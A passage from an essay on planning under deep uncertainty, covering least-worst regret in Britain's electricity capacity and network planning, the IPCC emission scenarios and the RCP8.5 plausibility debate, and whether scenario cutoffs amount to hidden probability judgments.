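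The result can fail when planners choose among separate projects, because they can't build half of one. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios, all of which matter. With all five scenarios included, the planner builds nothing. Deleting any one scenario leads the planner to build something, and each deletion leads to a different set of projects. The panel would therefore have to get five judgments right instead of two.

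### Probabilities that give the same answer

Zachary finds that a planner minimising expected cost would also have arrived at 47.8 GW by assigning a probability of 0.68 to the low-demand sensitivity, 0.32 to the cold one and zero to the other 17 scenarios. National Grid never adopted these probabilities, and many other sets would give the same figure.

The illustrative curves show roughly where 0.68 and 0.32 come from. At 47.8 GW, an extra megawatt costs £49,000. If demand is low, it prevents about £12,000 of losses, a net cost of £37,000. In the cold scenario it prevents about £127,000 of losses, a net gain of £78,000. Buying the extra megawatt therefore breaks even when the cold scenario has a probability of 37/(37 + 78), or 0.32. That figure depends on how far apart the two scenarios are and on the shape of their curves, not on how often Britain has cold winters.

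Zachary also tried equal probabilities on different sets of scenarios.

| Method | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Least-worst regret, all 19 scenarios | 47.8 |
| Equal probabilities, five core scenarios | 47.7 |
| Equal probabilities, National Grid's four core scenarios | 48.0 |
| Equal probabilities, all 19 scenarios | 48.0 |
| Equal probabilities, 18 scenarios without the department's | 48.1 |

The methods nearly agree. The gap between 47.8 and 48.0 GW is worth about £10 million a year at National Grid's price for new capacity. Zachary says the methods agree in this case because the regret curves have almost the same shape, differing mainly by a shift left or right, and because the scenarios are fairly evenly spaced between the extremes.

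Although the two methods start with similar answers, they respond very differently to changes in the list of scenarios. Suppose the operator makes the cold sensitivity slightly harsher, so that the best capacity for that scenario rises by 0.1 GW. With the illustrative curves, the least-worst regret answer rises by about 0.07 GW, while the answer from equal probabilities on 19 scenarios rises by only about 0.01 GW. The experts who decide how cold that winter should be therefore have several times as much influence under least-worst regret.

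The operator responded to this criticism. After Zachary and Anderson presented their analysis to it, the 2017 capacity report used that analysis to examine the effect of the sensitivities in detail, and that year's recommendation did not change. According to Anderson and Zachary, the panel was still concerned in 2021 about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

### Limiting the probability of a variant

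Anderson and Zachary propose keeping the core scenarios and their variants but limiting how likely each variant can be relative to its core scenario. Their proposal is minimax expected regret with a particular credal set. Their paper gives the general method, and Anderson applies it to the 2015 data.

In the original list, only the two central core scenarios had variants, seven each. Anderson adds the missing variants for the other three, making five families of eight scenarios. Within each family, a variant must be at least a tenth as probable as the core scenario, and no more probable than it. For each capacity, the planner finds the probabilities within these limits that make each family's expected regret as large as possible. The planner then chooses the capacity for which the highest of these five expected regrets is lowest.

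These limits stop a single sensitivity from dominating the calculation. Suppose the core scenario has a weight of 1, and the worst case gives one variant the same weight and the other six the minimum of 0.1. The weights add up to 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.1, or 2.6, so the first variant has a probability of 1/2.6, about 38%, compared with 100% under ordinary least-worst regret. The limits also keep every variant in the calculation, with a probability of at least about 1.4% within its family.

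With these limits, the recommended capacity is 47.65 GW instead of 47.79 GW, which would save about £7 million a year, a small amount for a national electricity system. The greater benefit is that more scenarios affect the result. Because there is only one quantity to set, two families determine the answer, but every scenario in those families can contribute to it. Anderson and Zachary call this an "attractive compromise".

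Setting the limits requires a judgment about probability. The lower limit of one-tenth doesn't follow from any fact about British winters, and with a limit of zero the favoured variant's probability could reach 50%. A panel may still find it easier to agree that a variant is no more likely than its core scenario than to agree on the probability of either. The limits apply only within a family, so the worst case can put all the probability on a single family. An implausible core scenario therefore keeps its full influence, and the panel still has to decide which core scenarios to admit.

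### Network planning and robust Bayesian analysis

The operator also chooses reinforcements to the transmission network, such as new or upgraded lines. Least-worst regret has another weakness here, because adding a candidate project that the planner then rejects can change which of the others are chosen. Anderson and Zachary illustrate this with three projects. The table shows how much each project adds to total cost in each scenario, and negative figures are savings.

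| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Least-worst regret selects Y alone if all three projects are on offer, but X and Y together if Z is not. Z isn't built in either case. But offering Z raises the best saving available in scenario C from 2 to 4, which raises the regret of X and Y together in that scenario from 1 to 3. A company could therefore defeat a rival's project by submitting one that it didn't expect to win. Screening the scenarios doesn't prevent this, so somebody has to screen the projects too.

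In February 2025, Dent and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh called the rule's objectivity "illusory", using the capacity auctions as an example. They describe the result as a weighted average of the best decisions for the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios on the list, and say the choice of those two scenarios "might well be made on the basis of obtaining a seemingly reasonable answer". They give no evidence that anyone at the operator has done this, though the method would make it hard to detect. They also think weighting the regrets does not solve the problem.

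Dent and colleagues advised NESO to adopt robust Bayesian analysis for its new Centralised Strategic Network Plan. Planners would assign probabilities to the scenarios, choose the option with the lowest expected cost, and check whether they would still choose it if the probabilities, costs or scenarios changed. Dent and colleagues concede that some problems are too complicated for this method, with many branching paths and no agreement on probabilities, but they consider network planning well structured enough for it.

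The full project report, which Dent and colleagues wrote with the consultancy Frazer-Nash, gives another reason for the change. NESO now wants to build parts of the network before demand for them appears, and the report calls least-worst regret too risk averse for this. The consultants scored four methods against NESO's requirements and ranked robust Bayesian analysis first and least-worst regret second.

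The consultants then tested the two methods on data representative of an earlier network study, with four scenarios and five possible reinforcements, A to E, which can be combined in 32 ways. Least-worst regret selected all five, with a worst regret of £1.5 million. For the Bayesian analysis, they tried probabilities from 0 to 1 for each scenario. Building all five was cheapest for 99.4% of the combinations of probabilities, and building A, B and C was cheapest for almost all the rest. Whenever building all five was not the best choice, the Consumer Transformation scenario, in which consumers adopt electric heating, had a probability of 10% or less.

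In a second test, they added £10 million to the cost of building all five in one scenario, Falling Short, in which Britain decarbonises slowly. The increase was 0.04%, which implies an original cost of about £25 billion. Least-worst regret then selected A, B, C and E instead of all five. That choice was best for 57% of the combinations of probabilities, while building all five was still best for most of the others. If the planners believed that Falling Short had a probability of at least 40%, leaving out D was best for 84% of the combinations consistent with that belief.

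The second result is useful to a decision-maker because it shows that the choice is nearly a tie and identifies the belief that would settle it. But the report misleadingly calls these percentages "confidence". A share of 57% means that the option wins for 57% of the probability combinations the consultants tried, not that it has a 57% chance of being the best. That share could change if they sampled the combinations differently. Least-worst regret could also have shown the near tie if the analysts had reported the runner-up. The highest expected regrets in the Bayesian results are about £8.1 million for leaving out D and £9.8 million for building all five, a tiny difference for plans of this size.

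When planners narrow the range of probabilities for Falling Short, they apply a plausibility cutoff to probability distributions, much as the flood engineers did by capping the probability of extreme flooding. But in this method the range appears in the published analysis, where an opponent can challenge it.

NESO did not commit to the recommendation at the time. Its *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) reports support from stakeholders and executives, but proposes only "exploring the potential" of the method in the network plan as future work. In April 2026 NESO published its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology*, which assesses electricity network designs on economic, environmental and practical grounds and includes sensitivity analysis. Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) approved it that month, on condition that NESO supplied further detail. Sensitivity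 analysis is compatible with both robust Bayesian analysis and least-worst regret, so neither the recommendation nor the approval shows that the first has replaced the second in network planning.

### The risk premium in the capacity auctions

The capacity auctions have moved towards probabilities in a different way. NESO now represents more of the uncertainty with simulations that draw at random from distributions around a single base case, which leaves fewer separate sensitivities for the least-worst regret calculation. In 2025 NESO began adding a risk premium to the least-worst regret result, and the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported the premium as an ad hoc measure.

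NESO did the same in 2026. It recommended a target of 5.0 GW for the one-year-ahead auction covering 2027/28, including a premium of 0.4 GW. At the price in the 2015 report, 0.4 GW would cost about £20 million a year. The Panel of Technical Experts accepts the premium because it keeps the level of caution consistent with earlier government decisions, and explains that the premium is needed because the list of sensitivities is shorter.

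Zachary's theorem suggests why. If the operator moves a harsh winter from the list of scenarios into a distribution, the most demanding remaining scenario is milder and the least-worst regret answer falls, even if nobody believes harsh winters have become less likely. The premium then restores some of the security that the longer list provided.

The old lists had therefore been influencing how secure Britain's electricity supply would be. The official standard allows an expected 3 hours of shortage a year, but because the operator applied it through least-worst regret over a range of sensitivities, the expected shortage in its base case was lower. The panel describes the extra security as a "revealed" preference of the operator and of ministers. They may well have wanted it, and the panel notes that three reviews of the capacity market have described the resulting targets as cost-effective.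 But the level of security depended partly on a technical discussion about which sensitivities to include, held with a panel that has no remit to say how much security the country should buy.

The panel wants the government to review the reliability standard and the values of lost load and new capacity, which are more than ten years old. It also wants NESO to base any future premium on formal criteria, such as a stated percentile of the simulated risk. Under such a rule, NESO might buy enough capacity to cover 90% of simulated winters, and ministers could debate whether 90% was the right figure.

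The change is incomplete. In 2023 the panel proposed a hybrid that would use probability distributions for weather, power station outages and demand, which can be estimated statistically, and separate scenarios for major structural changes or special events. NESO has since modelled statistically how often companies fail to deliver the capacity they promised, and has used expert assessments to describe uncertainty about demand. The panel says progress towards the full hybrid was slow over the past year, and there is no settled method for turning the simulations into a target. Least-worst regret remains in use, though the panel thinks statistical methods could handle some of the remaining sensitivities, such as those about the weather.

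The panel considers several dark, windless spells in one winter to be the greatest risk of long shortages, and it warns that 34 years of historical weather may be too few to model the largest risks. NESO is preparing a larger set of forward-looking weather data. Until that is ready, experts will still have to judge how bad a winter to include, whether they describe that winter as a scenario or as the tail of a distribution.

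## Climate emission scenarios published without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emission scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them were. Researchers, officials and journalists have been interpreting scenarios of this kind ever since. Climate scientists publish them for anyone to use, and a set can stay in use for a decade or more. Britain's electricity operator, by contrast, revises its scenarios every year and discusses them with a panel that knows the models.

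Few users of the scenarios were applying minimax regret. Most used them in climate simulations, studies of crops and coasts, estimates of economic damage and plans for adaptation. But the scenario developers, like a planner preparing to calculate regrets, had decided which futures to include and assigned them no probabilities.

### The scenarios of 2000

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contained 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The report used six computer models and sorted the scenarios into four families, each with its own story about population, growth, technology and relations between countries. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. Even so, total carbon dioxide emissions over the period ranged from about 770 billion to 2,540 billion tonnes of carbon.

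The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) states that there is "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario". But it still applied a cutoff by excluding what it called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. Some may have been left out because they were hard to model, but the word "surprise" suggests that the IPCC also considered them less likely than the scenarios it kept.

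### The exchange in *Nature*

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to the lack of probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (May 2001). He said that a response to global warming has to begin with an assessment of how likely it is. Without published probabilities, he argued, users would supply their own, though most knew much less than the scenario developers about the assumptions behind each scenario.

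The simplest approach is to assign equal probabilities, but the result depends on whether the user counts scenarios or families. Of the 40 scenarios, 17 belonged to the A1 family, which describes rapid economic growth, and only 6 to the A2 family, which describes a divided world with a large population. If every scenario is equally likely, A1 has a probability of 42.5% and A2 has 15%. If the four families are equally likely, each has 25%. The number of scenarios in a family reflects how many versions the modellers produced and is not evidence of how the world will develop.

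Schneider soon had an example. In July 2001, two climate modellers treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely because the IPCC had assigned them no likelihoods. They combined the scenarios with estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and concluded that without climate policy there was a 90% probability of between 1.7 and 4.9°C of warming from 1990 to 2100, a probability based partly on a count of scenarios.

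Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, defended the decision the same month in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Researchers can estimate frequencies by counting past floods or repeating an experiment, but emissions in 2100 will result from a century of human choices that influence one another and happen only once, so no meaningful frequency exists.

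This is a good argument against presenting a scenario's probability as a measured frequency, but not against Schneider's request for probabilities, because subjective probabilities don't require repeatable events.

A better argument for withholding probabilities is that readers of a forecast can change the outcome. If governments learn that very high emissions have a probability of 10%, they may do less to cut emissions, or they may pass laws that make the figure too high. British planners had a similar reason for not publishing a probability that their own government would choose hydrogen heating. Scenario authors can avoid much of this problem by giving conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a given level of emissions if governments adopt no new climate policies. They can estimate these without predicting what governments will do.

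The dispute continued in *Nature*, where *Avoiding hazards of best-guess climate scenarios* (Grubler, O'Neill and Van Vuuren, 2006) argued against relying on a best guess. Brian O'Neill and Detlef van Vuuren later helped decide which scenario was no longer plausible.

### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

For the IPCC assessment of 2013 and 2014, researchers adopted four new pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Its developers did not say how likely it was. When they chose it, about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

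RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four with no climate policy, so it was the one available as a baseline for showing what policy could achieve. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group, says that RCP8.5's developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario but that scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* instead says that RCP8.5 was meant from the start to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

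The phrase "business as usual" probably caused some of the confusion. Modellers can use it to mean only that a scenario contains no climate policy, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are. A reader who understood it that way was in effect told that RCP8.5 was the most likely future.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in *Nature* in January 2020. RCP8.5 required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, and they thought existing policies and cheaper clean energy pointed to roughly 3°C of warming, well below the 5°C often associated with the pathway. They wrote, as quoted in Grist's *That dystopian hellscape keeping you up at night*, that the world of RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year". Scientific American reported that they also worried that treating the pathway as the expected future could make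 climate targets look less achievable than they are.

Other climate scientists were unconvinced or unimpressed. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) contrasted Hausfather's 3°C with the 3 to 5°C range usually cited from past IPCC projections. A contributor to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but found that conclusion "not very substantive".

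Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 more directly later in 2020. They found that its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions were within 1% of the historical total. According to a summary of their paper by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, RCP8.5 was also a good match for current and stated policies up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match was misleading, because RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from changes in land use, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

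Even if Schwalm and colleagues were right about the total, it would not settle the argument about 2100, because much of the extra coal in RCP8.5 comes after 2050. Two pathways with similar totals at mid-century can have very different emissions by 2100. RCP8.5 might therefore be a reasonable choice for designing a culvert meant to last until 2050 but a poor one for a sea wall meant to last until 2100.

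### Two attempts to supply a number

As this dispute developed, two groups of researchers published estimates that readers could use to judge how likely such high emissions were. The estimates implied very different likelihoods.

Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, surveyed experts on economic growth and compared the answers with a statistical projection from historical data. Their main estimate for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 had a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, growth at the median rate multiplies average income by about 6.5, compared with 2.4 at one standard deviation below the median (1.0%) and 17 at one above (3.2%). From these growth estimates, they concluded that the probability of greenhouse gas concentrations exceeding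 those in RCP8.5 was more than 35%.

In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Emily Ho and colleagues (2019) asked experts to compare ranges of possible emissions in 2100 two at a time, once assuming business as usual and once assuming climate policy. The researchers then calculated each expert's probabilities from the comparisons. For example, if an expert finds a middle range twice as likely as a low one and four times as likely as a high one, and those ranges cover every possibility, the implied probabilities are 57% for the middle range, 29% for the low and 14% for the high. The experts disagreed widely, but they did not think all levels of emissions equally likely. Commentators have often summarised the result as a probability of about 5% for emissions as high as RCP8.5 under business as usual.

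The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Christensen and colleagues let economic growth vary and used a model to convert growth into emissions. In such a model, a very rich world tends to have high emissions unless the modeller also makes clean technology improve faster. An expert who judges emissions directly can consider the price of solar panels, how much coal companies can profitably mine, and the possibility that rich countries use less coal. The studies also measured different things, since concentrations in 2100 depend on emissions over the whole century and Ho's experts judged emissions in 2100 alone.

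The lower figure isn't necessarily better. Ho and colleagues, who included van Vuuren, suggested that experts may consider more factors than models include, but also that they may share the same assumptions or underestimate how much can change over a century. The growth study has an advantage on the last point because it shows how quickly modest disagreements compound.

Neither figure is the overall probability of RCP8.5, because both assume that governments don't adopt strong new climate policies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they adopt none by 2100, and that emissions can reach RCP8.5 levels only in that case. An estimate of 35% then becomes 7% overall, and an estimate of 5% becomes 1%. A user who overlooked the condition would overstate the risk by a factor of five.

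The gap between 35% and 5% would be large enough to change some decisions. In the flood-defence example, the town switches from the medium to the heavy defence when the cap on extreme flooding reaches 31%. Grübler and Nakicenovic could reasonably have cited this gap as evidence that a published probability would have looked more precise than anyone's knowledge justified. Schneider could have answered that readers would still have learned from a published range of 5% to 35% that RCP8.5 was not the expected future.

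### What the designers of the next scenarios decided

Climate modelling centres run the same scenarios so that they can compare their results. A group called ScenarioMIP designs the scenarios for the current round, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven scenarios that they expect to inform the next IPCC assessment.

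Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". This definition is based on probability but sets no numerical threshold. They consider a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise, and they call this a subjective judgment. One test they suggest is whether a causal path consistent with current scientific understanding leads to the outcome. For scenarios with strong climate policy, they also consider whether the necessary actions are physically, technologically, economically, socially and institutionally feasible.

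Van Vuuren and colleagues had noticed the problem of division in an earlier draft, the preprint of January 2025. They wrote that the likelihood of any scenario matching the future exactly is near zero, because there are so many possible futures. They therefore referred to the likelihood that a scenario comes close to reality on a few important variables, such as the amount of extra heating. This is a sensible repair because it judges a range of outcomes instead of one detailed story. But the likelihood depends on the width of the range, and they didn't specify how close a scenario must come.

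By then modellers were using SSP5-8.5 as the highest pathway. It succeeded RCP8.5 and has the same amount of heating in 2100. The designers' preprint said only that others had questioned the plausibility of SSP5-8.5. In the final paper of April 2026, they wrote that its emission levels "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

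Its replacement, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible". Governments abandon climate policies, nationalism and regional conflict reduce cooperation, and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's level, whereas under SSP5-8.5 carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple. High would still burn much more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves contain, though less than the estimated total that future prices and technology might make available.

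Van Vuuren and colleagues again gave no probabilities, arguing that these would require subjective judgments that are not widely shared. They did say they expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be considered less likely than those in the middle. Readers therefore get a rough ranking by likelihood and learn that every scenario is likely enough to matter, but they can't tell whether the probability of High is nearer to 1% or 20%.

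Dropping an emission scenario does not rule out the temperatures associated with it. The designers expect the new set to produce between about 1.5 and almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, but the climate may respond more strongly than in the central estimates. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling groups, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C under the new high-end scenario. The IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 was about 4.4°C late in the century. A town may therefore still be right to plan for 4°C of warming, even if emissions never reach the levels in SSP5-8.5.

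### Whether users infer probabilities anyway

The history largely supports Schneider's prediction. Some users treated the scenarios of 2000 as equally likely, and many later treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. The scenario authors had endorsed neither of these very different inferences, but their disclaimers did little to prevent them. Van Vuuren and colleagues now state that High is not a business-as-usual scenario and that Medium, which continues the policies of 2025, is not the most likely one. But a busy official who sees scenarios called High, Medium and Low may well plan for Medium.

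It is harder to show that publishing probabilities would have worked better. RCP8.5 might have become the standard comparison anyway, because it was the only pathway of its generation without climate policy. Users could also have dropped the conditions attached to a published probability, as they dropped the disclaimers.

Many users did not need a probability. A scientist studying how rainfall responds to warming can use a high-emission pathway because its effects stand out from natural variation. An engineer can use an extreme pathway to find out when a barrier would fail, or to calculate how likely high sea levels would have to be before a stronger barrier paid for itself. A very unlikely scenario can still be useful for these purposes, provided nobody presents the result as a forecast.

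Minimax regret gives an extreme pathway more influence than most of these uses do. Suppose a town is choosing the height of a sea wall, and each centimetre too high costs as much as each centimetre too low. If the mildest scenario requires a wall of 1 metre and RCP8.5 requires 2 metres, the minimax regret height is 1.5 metres. If a milder high scenario that requires 1.7 metres replaces RCP8.5, the height drops to 1.35 metres, and the town doesn't have to infer a probability for either scenario.

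### When a plausibility verdict goes out of date

The phrase "have become implausible" implies that the highest pathway was once plausible, and some evidence supports this. Global emissions rose quickly in the 2000s, and climate scientists reported in 2009 that emissions were above the highest of the IPCC's 2000 scenarios. A panel that met that year might have worried that its top scenario was too low. Solar and wind power then became much cheaper, and more governments adopted climate policies.

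Some critics think the pathway was doubtful from the start. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that scenarios with a large return to coal relied on outdated ideas about how much coal people could economically extract. If they were right, the verdict partly corrects an old mistake. The designers give changes in the world as their reasons, but both explanations can be true, and cheaper renewables would make an overestimate of coal use worse.

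Emissions above the High scenario could also become plausible again. That scenario already assumes that governments reverse their climate policies, but the reversal could be larger than its designers expect. They acknowledge that views on plausibility change and that the future may fall outside the range of their scenarios.

Probabilities also go out of date, but they can change gradually, while a verdict of plausible or implausible changes all at once. If the designers had given SSP5-8.5 a probability of 5% in one edition and 2% in the next, a planner could have adjusted by a similar amount.

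The slow production of climate scenarios makes this worse. In the previous round, about five years passed between preparing the scenario data and completing the final climate model runs, and studies of local impacts came even later. A planner who takes a scenario from such a study relies on a plausibility judgment that may be ten years old.

The public can also mistake a new verdict for an admission of error. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes how the president of the United States responded to the 2026 paper by posting that a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG". RCP8.5 described one possible future, and its developers had never said it would happen. But they had never said how likely it was either, so they had no published probability to cite in their defence.

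## Whether every cutoff is a probability judgment

The designers of the newest climate scenarios define plausibility by likelihood, so their cutoff is openly a judgment about probability. Many planners who use minimax regret would deny that their own cutoffs are probability judgments, but critics suspect that they have only hidden their probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad, discussing a related method, call this a worry about "smuggling in probabilities via the back door".

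The suspicion covers three charges. The exclusion charge is that an analyst who drops a scenario has judged it improbable enough to ignore. The as-if charge is that the planner's final choice makes sense only for someone with particular probabilities in mind. The equal-treatment charge is that a cutoff gives every scenario on the list the same standing and every other scenario none, which no sensible opinion about likelihood would support. A planner who has to accept one charge may still be able to reject the others.

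### Other reasons for dropping a scenario

The exclusion charge assumes that a town that drops extreme flooding from its list is planning as if no such flood will happen, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that only a low probability could justify planning this way, but the planner has several replies to that second assumption.

A scenario can be dropped because it conflicts with known facts, as trapped river water does in a town with no river. It can also be dropped because it doesn't affect the choice. While extreme flooding is on the list, the town can drop serious flooding without changing the result, because the largest regrets remain 240 for Light, 140 for Medium and 50 for Heavy. The engineers can establish this by arithmetic, but they have to check it against the rest of the list. If extreme flooding has already been dropped, dropping serious flooding as well leaves only the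 mild future, and the town builds the light defence instead of the medium one.

Finally, planners may choose the scenarios for a purpose that has little to do with prediction. Anderson and Zachary note that National Grid's scenarios reflect different ways for Britain to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Researchers call this backcasting, because the analyst starts from a goal and works back to the paths that lead there. A list built entirely this way leaves out every future in which Britain misses the target, even if missing it is more likely than not. The analysis then shows which network to build if Britain meets the target, and a planner who forgets that condition may build the wrong one.

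These replies work for many exclusions, but not for extreme flooding, the one that matters most in the flood table. Extreme flooding is consistent with everything the engineers know, it changes the choice, and it is what a flood defence is for. An engineer could still drop it on the grounds that it would be too surprising, in Shackle's sense, or that it contradicts something the town may take for granted, in Levi's. Neither is a mathematical probability, but both are judgments about how strongly to expect the flood, and a resident who asked why the plan left it out would get much the same answer in each case. For exclusions of this kind, the charge seems right if "probability judgment" means any judgment about how strongly to expect something, but it is too strong if it means that the engineer must have a number.

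### How much a yes-or-no judgment claims

An engineer who drops a scenario claims less than one who gives it a probability of 3%. To see how much less, take expected cost as the standard and ask when the town could safely have ignored extreme flooding. The break-even probability is the probability of a scenario at which two options have equal expected cost. Heavy costs 40 more than Medium if flooding is mild, 35 more if it is serious and 140 less if it is extreme. If a, b and c are the probabilities of mild, serious and extreme flooding, Heavy is therefore the cheaper of the two when

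140c > 40a + 35b.

The break-even value of c depends slightly on how the remaining probability divides between mild and serious flooding. The last column of the table repeats the calculation assuming that an extreme flood would cost £200 million more behind either of the weaker defences, which raises Medium's cost in that scenario from £200 million to £400 million.

| Division of the remaining probability | Break-even, original costs | Break-even, costlier extreme flood |
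|---|---|---|
| All on mild flooding | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| Equal | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| All on serious flooding | 20.0% | 9.3% |

With the original costs, an engineer who prefers Medium to Heavy only needs to believe that the chance of extreme flooding is less than one in five. As with a cap on the probability, people with very different estimates can agree on that, which is a substantial advantage in a public inquiry.

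The table also shows a weakness in screening. To exclude the costlier flood safely, an engineer needs to be confident that its probability is below about 9%. A panel that screens scenarios before anyone has calculated the regrets can't know how low a probability must be to exclude a scenario safely, so it may apply the same standard of "implausible" to a £200 million flood and a £2 billion one.

A panel that makes yes-or-no judgments, like one that ranks scenarios by surprise, can miss risks that accumulate. If it discards 30 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 1%, there is a 30% chance that one of them will happen. To be sure that it has not discarded too much, the panel has to judge how likely the discarded scenarios are in total, which is close to estimating a probability.

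### A ranking that deep uncertainty denies

Under deep uncertainty, by definition, analysts cannot rank plausible futures by likelihood. But if the engineers call one future plausible and another implausible, they seem to have ranked the two.

If plausibility means likelihood, the engineers have made a judgment about likelihood by applying the cutoff, but the definition may allow this. It requires only that people be unable to rank the futures already on the list. The engineers could consistently sort futures into two groups, believe that every future in one is more likely than any in the other, and have no view about the order within either group.

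That position is strange for floods, though, because every flood that reaches six metres also reaches five, so a flood of at least six metres cannot be more likely than one of at least five. Anyone who draws a line on that scale can also order the events on the plausible side of it. It is much more believable that someone cannot rank futures that differ in kind, such as a Britain heated by hydrogen and one heated by electricity. Planners' lists tend to contain both sorts of difference. The differences that mattered in the British capacity auctions were ones people can rank, since a very cold winter is rarer than a fairly cold one.

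A cutoff also requires more knowledge than some accounts of deep uncertainty allow. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a scale of uncertainty that W. E. Walker and others proposed in 2003. Under scenario uncertainty, people know the range of possible outcomes but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to give any outcome a probability. Recognised ignorance is a deeper level, where even the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. A panel at that level has no grounds for calling anything implausible. Minimax regret with a cutoff therefore can't be a method for the deepest uncertainty, although planners sometimes recommend it as one.

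Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for people whose probabilities are imprecise, such as a range. A planner who confidently drops the asteroid probably belongs there, with a range close to zero for the asteroid and very wide ranges for everything else. Dent and colleagues make a compatible point in a fairly sympathetic account of deep uncertainty. They accept that some of its methods use no explicit probabilities, but add that relative likelihoods "continue to be important".

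### The least favourable prior

The as-if charge starts from the planner's choice instead of the list. In *Rational Decisions*, first published in 1952, Good (1992) discussed how Wald's theory of statistics relates to rational behaviour and held that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable prior is reasonable.

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing the data. The least favourable prior is the set of scenario probabilities that an opponent would choose to make the town's expected regret as high as possible, knowing that the town will respond with the option that minimises it. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, similarly describe a decision-maker playing against a bookie who chooses a distribution from a given set.

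In the flood table, the opponent does best by assigning probabilities of 77.8% to mild flooding, zero to serious flooding and 22.2% to extreme flooding. Medium and Heavy then each have an expected regret of 38.9, and Light has 53.3. The town would do better with Heavy if the opponent made extreme flooding more likely, and with Medium if the opponent made it less likely.

The link with minimax regret is exact if the town can choose by lottery. If it builds Medium with a probability of 27.8% and Heavy with a probability of 72.2%, its expected regret is 38.9 when flooding is mild or extreme, and about 25 when flooding is serious. No other lottery has a lower maximum expected regret. By the minimax theorem in game theory, this maximum equals the lowest expected regret the town can achieve under the least favourable prior, and the best lottery is a best response to that prior. A town that adopts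 the lottery therefore behaves as if it believed the prior.

The result of Good's test therefore depends on whether the town's engineers could believe these probabilities. They could probably accept 22.2% for extreme flooding as a cautious figure, but they could hardly accept that serious flooding is impossible when extreme flooding has more than one chance in five. By this test, the minimax solution looks unreasonable.

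A defender of minimax regret can reply that nobody in the town ever held the prior, which was derived from the costs. Raising the cost of an extreme flood behind the weaker defences by £200 million lowers the flood's probability under the least favourable prior from 22.2% to 10.5%, although the flood is no less likely to happen. This reply works well against the charge that the planner is concealing an opinion. It doesn't fully answer Good, who can say that a choice that fits only an absurd opinion is bad, whatever the planner was thinking.

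### Choices that no probabilities support

Towns don't usually choose sea walls by lottery, and when a planner has to pick a single option, there may be no prior that fits the choice. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios, in which the costs equal the regrets.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
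| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret selects x, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for each of the others. But no probabilities for the scenarios give x the lowest expected cost. Choosing between y and z by tossing a fair coin costs 2.5 on average in Scenarios 1 and 2, and 1 in Scenario 3. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of y and z has an expected cost of 2.5 or less, while x always costs at least 3.

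Implied probabilities are those that would lead a minimiser of expected cost to choose the option that another rule selected. None exist here, so the planner can't be acting on them, and the as-if charge is false. This may not help minimax regret, because an opponent will say that an option nobody could favour on any view of the future is a poor choice. The planner can answer that x is the only option that guarantees a regret below 5, and that a town left with the wrong wall is no better off because a coin toss chose it.

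When the options form a continuous range and the cost curves are convex, supporting probabilities always exist, a result Anderson and Zachary attribute to Shapiro and Kleywegt. Zachary's 0.68 and 0.32 for the 2015 capacity report are an example. The charge is also correct in the simplest problems. With two options and two scenarios, each favouring a different option, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as giving each scenario a probability of one half. That is why applying it to Savage's bet on petrol engines amounted to assuming even odds.

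### Whether a cutoff expresses a fixed belief

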